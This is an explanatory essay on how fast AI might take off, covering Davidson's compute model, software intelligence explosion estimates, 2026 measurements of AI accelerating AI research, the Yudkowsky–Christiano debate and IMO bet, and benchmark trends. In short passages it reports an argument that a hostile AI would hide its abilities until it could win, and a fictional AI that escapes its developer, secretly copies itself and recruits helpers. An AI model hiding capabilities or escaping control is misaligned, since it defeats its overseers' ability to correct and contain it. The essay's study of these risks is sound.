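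Davidson then estimated how much AI would have to improve between those points, measured in effective compute. This is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Astral Codex Ten lists some of the limited evidence. More and less able people differ by less than tenfold in brain size, which suggests a small gap. But the hundredfold step between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 looked smaller than the step from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it, which suggests a larger gap.

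Effective compute grows when companies spend more on training, when chips get cheaper and when algorithms improve. Davidson calculated that if companies used AI only for demonstrations, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and takeoff would last eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and raise output, which pays for larger training runs, cut it to about five. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times, the median fell to about three. One reason is that a world in which AGI is easy to build cannot have a very large gap to cross. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

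Davidson did not adopt the simulation's results unchanged.

| Chance that takeoff is no longer than this | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 percent | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50 percent | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80 percent | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90 percent | 12.5 years | 20 years |

He widened the range at both ends because the simulation left out some kinds of sudden progress, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. He therefore estimated about a 10% chance that takeoff would last three or four months, a 50% chance that it would last less than three years, and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten years.

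The takeoffs of under a year come largely from spending. If AGI is easy to build, the leading company will be using only a small fraction of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20 percent mark. It can then cross most of the gap by buying or renting more. Christiano also relied on heavy investment at every stage, but here it produces a shorter takeoff than he expected.

Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can raise total output. Davidson modelled this with ρ, a parameter economists use for how easily one input can replace another, and set it at −0.5. At that value, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises output at most fourfold if people carry on with the other half as before. The limit is a hundredfold when AI does nine tenths of the tasks, and ten thousandfold when it does 99 percent. Progress therefore speeds up steeply as AI takes over the last tasks, even though no single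 one is a breakthrough. Christiano had argued that firms would soften this effect by accepting slightly worse work from machines.

Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows why. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, and that doublings are a hundred times harder by the time AGI arrives. The same team would then need 200 years for one doubling. But a tenth of the computers that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish the doubling in about two weeks. The original calculation rounds this up to a month. It also assumes that λ is 1, meaning that research speeds up in proportion to the number of workers. If λ is 0.6, having 5,000 times as many workers makes research only about 170 times as fast, and the first doubling takes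 more than a year.

Davidson's report shows that gradual progress can produce a takeoff of about three years, but it assumes that progress will be gradual. It takes for granted that AI improves continuously with research effort and that enough computing power would have sufficed to train AGI with the methods of 2020. Anyone who thinks AGI requires an idea we don't yet have will reject that starting point. The model also has sixteen main parameters and some fifty lesser ones. Astral Codex Ten found that changing most of them moved the date of AGI but left the acceleration in place. The acceleration did disappear with a heavy enough penalty for crowding researchers together, and with the model's own "conservative" settings. Davidson also guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which already looked far too late a few months after he published.

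### How hard is the next doubling?

Davidson returned to the research loop with Daniel Eth in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered AI that can do every part of AI research while the world's stock of computers stays the same. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress then keeps accelerating.

Their illustration uses AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one AI finishes it in two months, and the same computers can then run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen, so each doubling is slower than the last and progress fizzles. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second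 takes six weeks and the third less than five, and the whole infinite series of doublings is over after eight months. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

Forethought calls this balance the return to software research, which corresponds to λ/β in the equation above. Researchers can estimate it before AI does any of the work. When software improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated λ/β for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and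 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

These figures suggest acceleration but don't establish it. Forethought guessed that software might double every month or two once AI did all the research, compared with about every six months in 2025. If the first doubling takes one month and we ignore duplicated effort, a return of 1.4 makes each doubling 18 percent shorter than the last, and the doubling times add up to a mathematical limit of about five and a half months. A return of 0.8 makes each doubling 19 percent longer. Both values lie inside Epoch's range for a single field.

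Even a return of 0.7 would produce a burst of progress. The first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a gain of about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought compared this, very roughly, with the annual improvement in leading AI systems at the time, which also drew on new chips and bigger budgets. But the new gains would start from systems that could already do the work of the people building them.

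Epoch's method counted researchers, but the researchers' computers also became far more powerful over the same years. If part of the progress came from running more experiments, the method overstates how much the researchers contributed, and adding millions of AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the estimate implies.

### Experiments, data and the rest of the economy

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill developed this objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). They assumed that computing power supplies about two thirds of research input and labour only a third. Doubling the number of AI researchers with the same computing power then raises total effort by only 26 percent. The return falls about threefold, to below 1. Forethought's 1.4 would drop to under 0.5, and the fastest case in the table at the start of this section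 would become a slowdown in which each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last.

AI laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

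Forethought responds that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains a test system with half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many tests. The capacity for experiments then grows along with the software, which restores the full feedback loop. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less and less computing power. If they have to test ideas on systems close to the size of the final one, and that size is fixed by the computers available, the number of useful experiments will hardly rise.

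The evidence is mixed on how easily laboratories can replace computing power with labour. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative price of the two and reached no firm conclusion. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Many improvements therefore seem to help only on bigger machines. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large machines because they knew larger machines were coming, and they might have found other methods if the machines had stopped growing.

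Laboratories could narrow the disagreement with an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

Training time is another limit. A new generation of AI can take months to train, so software cannot double every few weeks if each improvement has to wait for a new system. Forethought replies that companies can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. They can, but gains used this way can't also make the next system more capable, so the feedback loop would still run more slowly than the simple model implies.

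Acceleration might also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the parts use equal amounts of computing power, cutting one part's use to zero at most doubles overall efficiency. After that, progress depends on the part AI can't help with. They call such episodes growth spurts. A few months of rapid improvement, even perfectly measured, would not show that the loop could sustain itself.

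Even a self-sustaining loop could be narrow. AI might become superhuman at writing efficient code and designing training methods without improving nearly as quickly at running a company or treating patients. In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most kinds of work. He thinks learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples. He also thinks simulations would not help much, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

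Reed's argument fits the way companies have trained AI so far, on vast numbers of examples or on problems with checkable answers. It would be weaker if automated research found a better way for AI to learn. A person can become competent at a new job in a few months with very little data, so learning that way is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover methods that let AI learn during ordinary use. Until that happens, they think acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad, with mathematics, games and software advancing faster than messier fields.

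If practice and computing power are scarce, ordinary economic activity becomes more important, because it supplies both. Firms that use AI generate examples of real work, and their payments finance more chips. Some writers at Epoch AI expect broad automation across the economy to matter more than automated research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips and helps produce more of them.

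The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these effects outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. So a small amount of automation elsewhere might be enough to make growth explosive, even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. In the model, bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the critics' disagreement is about whether it will.

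These estimates are only partly independent. Davidson helped write four of the models discussed here, and Whitfill, who raised the objection about experiments, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham. Most of the models draw on Epoch AI's measurements of past progress. The models use the same form of equation, with different values for a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### How strong is the loop now?

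The best-known scenario of a fast loop is *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, companies in the scenario fully automate AI research in 2027, which leads to an intelligence explosion. It is not yet 2027, but measurements from 2026 give some idea of how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

On 15 September 2026, Cunningham, of the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, and his co-authors published the most direct estimate of whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if human staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model, the acceleration continues when the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

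The first number is the return to research, λ/β, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.

The second number is how much a gain in software efficiency raises an AI system's capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points, or 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

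The third number is how much each extra point speeds up research. Nobody has measured it directly, so the authors calculated how large it would have to be. With the first two numbers at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, which means each point on the index has to raise AI research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

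To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all, and one influential trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a survey Anthropic reported in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

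The authors concluded that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They called the calculation very rough, and modest changes to its inputs would change the conclusion. The 9 percent figure is probably too high, since the authors thought it very likely that Anthropic's engineers had overestimated their gain. Technical workers in METR's own 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. If those gains applied here, each point would correspond to only about 2 to 4 percent. Labour is also only one input to research, so faster engineers speed up research by less than they speed up their own work.

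The threshold could also be too high. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate that puts the gain at tenfold when every stage of development is included. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. But research effort has probably also been more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation makes a self-sustaining loop in September 2026 look unlikely, but it can't rule one out.

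An average over 16 points also hides any change in how much each point is worth. If the first ten points had raised productivity by half and the last six had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six would have raised it by about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. The paper doesn't claim that this happened, but it does predict that the value of a point will rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

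The other evidence of a stronger loop comes mostly from the laboratories' measurements of themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. It also reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

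None of these figures measures how much faster AI research is going. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because people write more code when AI makes it easier. If writing code took up 40 percent of a research project, making it instant would shorten the project by 40 percent, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, however many lines the AI produced. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is in a share of unknown size, which could have started near zero. The rise does show that the company was willing to take scarce computing power away from other research to run AI programmers, which is better evidence of their value than a survey. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is the most relevant to the loop, because choosing good experiments gets more out of limited computing power.

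Tests of research skill show similarly uneven results. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety reports on their 2026 models, AI generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve optimization problems, but it failed most complex debugging problems. As the growth-spurt argument predicts for the early stages, AI helps a lot where a computer can check the answer quickly, and less where somebody has to work out what went wrong.

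In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could design its successor without human help and progress could still slow down if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them.

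## What did the defenders of a sudden jump reply, and who won the bet?

The models of the research loop assume that AI improves smoothly as people and machines put more work into it. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in the autumn of 2021, when he and Christiano argued on and off for about two months on a chat server and other researchers joined in. He thought Christiano had declared smooth progress the default and then explained away each exception. Christiano thought Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had proved him right without having made predictions beforehand.

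Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly over Christiano's phrase "slower takeoff means faster progress", which Yudkowsky thought hid a later arrival date. Christiano's own forecast supports the complaint, since a few months later he gave transformative AI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040.

### Smooth by which measure?

Yudkowsky agreed that after any upheaval a historian can find some quantity that had risen steadily, but he objected that nobody knows in advance which quantity matters, or where along it the upheaval will come. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a small gain on some test. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the rate of progress is the same. Similarly, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at predicting the next word of a standard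 collection of text mostly followed an old trend, but nobody could have worked out from the trend at what score a model would become useful.

Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast the things people care about, such as the money customers pay for AI, the jobs it does or its results on any benchmark in use, and he asked Yudkowsky to name a better measure if he had one. This answers the charge of picking trends after the event, as long as the gradualist names the trends in advance. But a forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still not know at what point AI becomes dangerous.

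Yudkowsky and Christiano argued most about the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and Yudkowsky regarded this as a clear break. Christiano cited a chart from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, which showed Go programs gaining about one stone (a step of handicap between players) a year since 1980. On that measure he put DeepMind about five years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that counting in stones understated the gap between strong amateurs and professionals, and said ordinary ratings were the obvious measure. Christiano then recalculated using ratings. DeepMind's strongest system was rated about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which had been improving by about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for faster computers and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten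 years ahead of trend.

AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump if it is at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, so Go was a borderline case by the leading gradualist's own estimate. He said this was because hardly anyone had been trying. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, and then a large laboratory put a whole team on the problem.

### Ideas that nobody else is working on

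Yudkowsky expected AGI to come about in the same way. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something true and useful that most people in a field have missed. He took Christiano to be assuming that AGI would involve no secrets, so nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before somebody else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky did not believe investors were that alert. If they were, he said, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared. Even with a trillion dollars going into AI, the crucial prototype might come from a small team outside the main effort, as AlphaGo came from about fifteen people while other companies spent billions on software.

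Christiano argued that making an invention valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the more an invention is worth, the more people work on it. The Wright brothers had few competitors because the first aeroplane was worth little, and by the time aeroplanes mattered, a whole industry was improving them. He concluded that secrets exist mostly where little money is at stake. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and expected trillions before the end. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

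In the autumn of 2021, a system called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as many frames as DeepMind's comparable system. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano outright. Christiano answered that the field had probably improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, and that only small academic groups were competing. He thought such jumps made up perhaps a tenth of progress in a field like this, or somewhat more. He would have been truly surprised if the method had turned out to be the missing ingredient for robots, because much larger and better-funded teams were already working on them.

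Another of Christiano's forecasts tested how quickly well-funded rivals catch up with a leader. Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and Yudkowsky asked how such a lead could last in a competitive industry. Christiano said the market had been too small to attract rivals, and predicted that the markup would shrink as AI grew. Nvidia's profit margins instead rose over the next three years. This is weak evidence about whether a research idea can stay hidden, but it shows that a leader can hold off well-funded rivals for longer than Christiano expected.

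Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why the history of ships and bridges should matter. He argued that an algorithm that needs little compute and can reason about science as well as a person either exists or doesn't, whatever happened with bridges. Someone standing in a bookshop, he said, has no reason to worry that most shops don't sell books. Carl Shulman answered that the record includes computer science, where many people had searched for years and rarely found a huge gain in one place. He added that AI that speeds up AI research would by itself produce wild acceleration, so expecting an unprecedented discovery at the same moment means expecting a second unlikely event on top of the first.

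Shulman's argument works well if the two events are independent, but Yudkowsky did not think they were. In his picture, the discovery of a general way of thinking starts the runaway improvement, so the two would naturally happen together.

### Prototypes that earn nothing

Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI systems would change the economy, even if they came first. A car that handles 99 percent of road situations is worth almost nothing, because nobody can let it drive alone. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. He thought regulation and habit would block most modest improvements, so the effects of an AI that could get around the authorities would appear all at once. He also expected a capable AI with hostile aims to hide its abilities until it could win.

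Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and data centres. Google was already about 1 percent of the American economy, and he could imagine it and its peers reaching 10 or 20 percent without most firms adopting much AI. He also applied his argument to self-improvement, reasoning that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier could have done so in a month and would have taken off first.

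This was his best reply, because a laboratory needs no regulator's approval to use AI in its own research. But he assumed there would be a long gap between weaker and stronger systems, which Yudkowsky disputed.

### The search for something to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that they should test their views, but they had trouble finding a test. As Alexander put it, Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth "until we suddenly die". Their predictions would therefore match until the end. For example, both would have predicted next year's benchmark results by extending the trend. Each also thought his own view was the ordinary one.

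Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on Christiano's side of the argument, suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than their trends. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms. He expected trends on popular benchmarks to hold, because researchers aim at them, and thought the surprises would show up in people's impressions of how intelligent a system is, which are much harder to score. Christiano guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a massive leap within two. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that wide, so it can't earn much credit for being right.

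Yudkowsky named some things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a $10 trillion training run and a four-year doubling of the economy. Christiano did not expect the training run until after people had faced the main danger from AI, but he offered a bet on growth. He put a 25 percent chance on four consecutive years of more than 10 percent growth before 2045. The problem with the bet was that Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world looked close.

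Some readers found Yudkowsky persuasive. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their probability of a slow result on Christiano's four-year test by about 4 points after the debate, to 69 percent. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7.

### Gold at the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally disagreed over the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school-age mathematicians have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. The IMO Grand Challenge was a proposal to build an AI that could win a gold medal there. Yudkowsky saw that the Metaculus forecast for this happening by 2025 was about 8 percent, and said his own figure was at least 16 percent. Christiano started below 4 percent but raised his figure after looking at actual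 problems and medal thresholds, as he explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold.

Christiano wrote down the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest, and the Grand Challenge's time limits applied. Yudkowsky objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that the system be open source, and wanted to bet on technical ability alone. They bet no money, only what Christiano called one "bit" of credit as a forecaster.

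| Event, in any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can win gold | 8 percent | 16 percent | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI can solve the hardest problem | 4 percent | no figure | No, by Christiano's definition |
| An AI can win bronze or silver | about 20 percent | no figure | Silver standard in 2024, with extra time |

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems within the time limits. Both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

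Yudkowsky won the bet. The Manifold market resolved to yes, and a commenter on the bet post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Alexander had described the deadline as "before 2025", and under that wording Christiano would have won.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem narrowly held. He had defined the hardest problem as problem six, or as problem three if six was geometry, or if six was algebra and three was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In 2024, DeepMind's system solved problem six, which only five contestants managed. But that year six was algebra and three was combinatorics, so problem three counted instead, and the system did not solve it. Christiano had written the rule because he expected, correctly, that some problems that are hard for people would be fairly easy for machines.

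### What one bit is worth

The ratio of the two forecasts measures how much a gold medal favours one forecaster over the other. Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who takes their figures at face value should double the odds on Yudkowsky:

odds afterwards = odds before × 0.16 / 0.08

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, a much smaller move towards Christiano.

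| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before | After a gold medal | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 9 percent |
| 30 percent | 46 percent | 28 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 48 percent |

Christiano had said in advance that an early gold would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. The 30 percent figure is close to the one chance in three that he gave Alexander. Moving from 30 to 50 percent implies that he thought an early gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not.

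There are good reasons to raise the weight on Yudkowsky's view by less than a factor of 2. Neither man had spent long on the question, and one reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more accurate. Christiano largely agreed that other people didn't have to double Yudkowsky's weight.

The outcome also differed a little from the event they bet on, because the AI systems won gold without solving the hardest problem. Christiano had said that such a result would move him in the same direction, but by less. If any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold, his figures leave 4 percent for gold without it. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem. If he would have said 8 percent, he had 8 percent left for gold without it, and the evidence still favours him two to one. If he would have said 12 percent, he had only 4 percent left, the same as Christiano, and the result favours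 neither man.

Both also gave much lower odds than early traders on the Manifold market, who put the chance between 40 and 58 percent. Yudkowsky did about three times worse than someone who had said 50 percent, and Christiano about six times worse. Christiano admitted he was uneasy about the bet because he suspected most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky. He would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

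### Early is not the same as sudden

Christiano was wrong about when AI would reach gold, but that doesn't mean AI got there in one leap. To test whether progress was continuous, the two would have needed to bet on how much AI would improve from one contest to the next, for example on whether any AI would go from below bronze to gold within a year.

Christiano made much the same point before the result came in. The bet mostly tested his intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in and one with almost no trend to extrapolate. The field had attracted little investment and had little economic value, so even a sudden success would not have contradicted his claim that progress is smooth in crowded, lucrative fields.

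A slightly worse system did come first, with silver in 2024 and gold in 2025. Yudkowsky could fairly object to that trend line too, because the 2024 system was built specially for mathematics and wrote its proofs in a formal computer language, while the 2025 winners were general language models that wrote in ordinary prose. He accused gradualists of choosing trends like this after the fact.

The result did bear on takeoff in one respect, which is why Christiano planned to change his mind so much. He thought an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put engineering effort and less on slow, predictable growth in the size of models. If a competent team could produce some abilities just by working on them, more abilities could arrive abruptly.

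### The view from Yudkowsky's side since then

Yudkowsky had also admitted mistakes, though he thought he had erred in the opposite direction from Christiano. In the 2021 exchange he said that 2015 to 2020 had gone further from Hanson's expectations than even he had predicted. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. That admission fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's, since ordinary scaling had kept producing more useful systems without anyone finding a separate secret of general intelligence.

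In 2022 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for a sudden change. He guessed that some team's AI would at some point apply its abilities far outside its training, master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and more or less singlehandedly threaten the world. He called this the "sharp left turn" because he expected the AI's abilities, but not its good behaviour, to carry over to new situations.

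Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their main argument is that developers grow AI systems by training them and cannot reliably choose the goals those systems end up with. This argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. In the book's long fictional example, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it but cannot overpower humanity at once. It first has to secretly copy itself, get money and recruit human helpers.

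Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2021. He described a scenario in which many companies compete, many small innovations add up and everyone can see which way the technology is heading. He thought AGI was unlikely to arrive this way, but he expected it to kill everyone even if it did.

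## Has AI capability risen smoothly since 2018?

Christiano offered to forecast AI's results on any benchmark in use, and there are now enough results to check whether systems have improved as steadily as he expected. Many sudden leaps would have counted heavily against his view, but steady progress can't refute Yudkowsky, who would also have forecast by extending past trends.

People use "jump" for three different events. The first is a step, where one system is far above the earlier trend. The second is a bend, where the trend gets steeper but no single system stands out. The third happens when a test covers a narrow range of difficulty, so ability may rise steadily while the score stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off near 100 percent. Only a step is a discontinuity in the sense AI Impacts used. A bend is compatible with continuous progress, though it makes every later stage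 arrive sooner.

### Two scales wide enough to show a trend

Most AI tests are too narrow to show a long trend. Researchers publish a test that every system does badly on, the best systems soon answer nearly all of it correctly, and scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

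Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round this, at first from nearly 40 tests. It uses a method from exam statistics. Each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, each model has an ability θ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Because some systems have taken both old and new tests, Epoch can score a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On any one question, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount.

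METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures AI capability in human time instead. METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The original tasks ranged from one-step jobs of a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

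| Model | Release | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

Steady gains on the index correspond to steady doublings of the horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index match one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

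Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent. Epoch's analysis of the METR series found a smaller acceleration, 40 percent, in October 2024. The acceleration appears larger in METR's own figures. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time to 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates put it at about four months. The acceleration is well supported, but its estimated size depends on where the analyst divides the data.

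Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so capability jumped and began to grow faster at about the same time. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up.

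The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

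### The first reasoning models in years of progress

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a sudden jump in the record, and the AI Impacts method can convert that jump into years of progress. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI scores it 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder, released 12 weeks earlier. The full o1, released that December, scored 12.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating all 12.7 points as one jump makes it look as large as possible, because it ignores o1-mini.

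| Earlier rate of progress | o1-mini | o1, treated as a single step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year (from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2.0 years ahead | 3.7 years ahead |
| 6 points a year (Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models) | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 points a year (Epoch's trend before April 2024) | 0.6 | 1.1 |

None of these jumps comes near the ten years that AI Impacts required. That threshold is very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast, as it was for AlexNet. At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would need a gain of more than 80 points in a single release. All the progress from GPT-4 to November 2026 totals 48 points. A jump of two to four years is modest by the survey's standards, but it would be large if Christiano was right that AI's impact doubled about every year.

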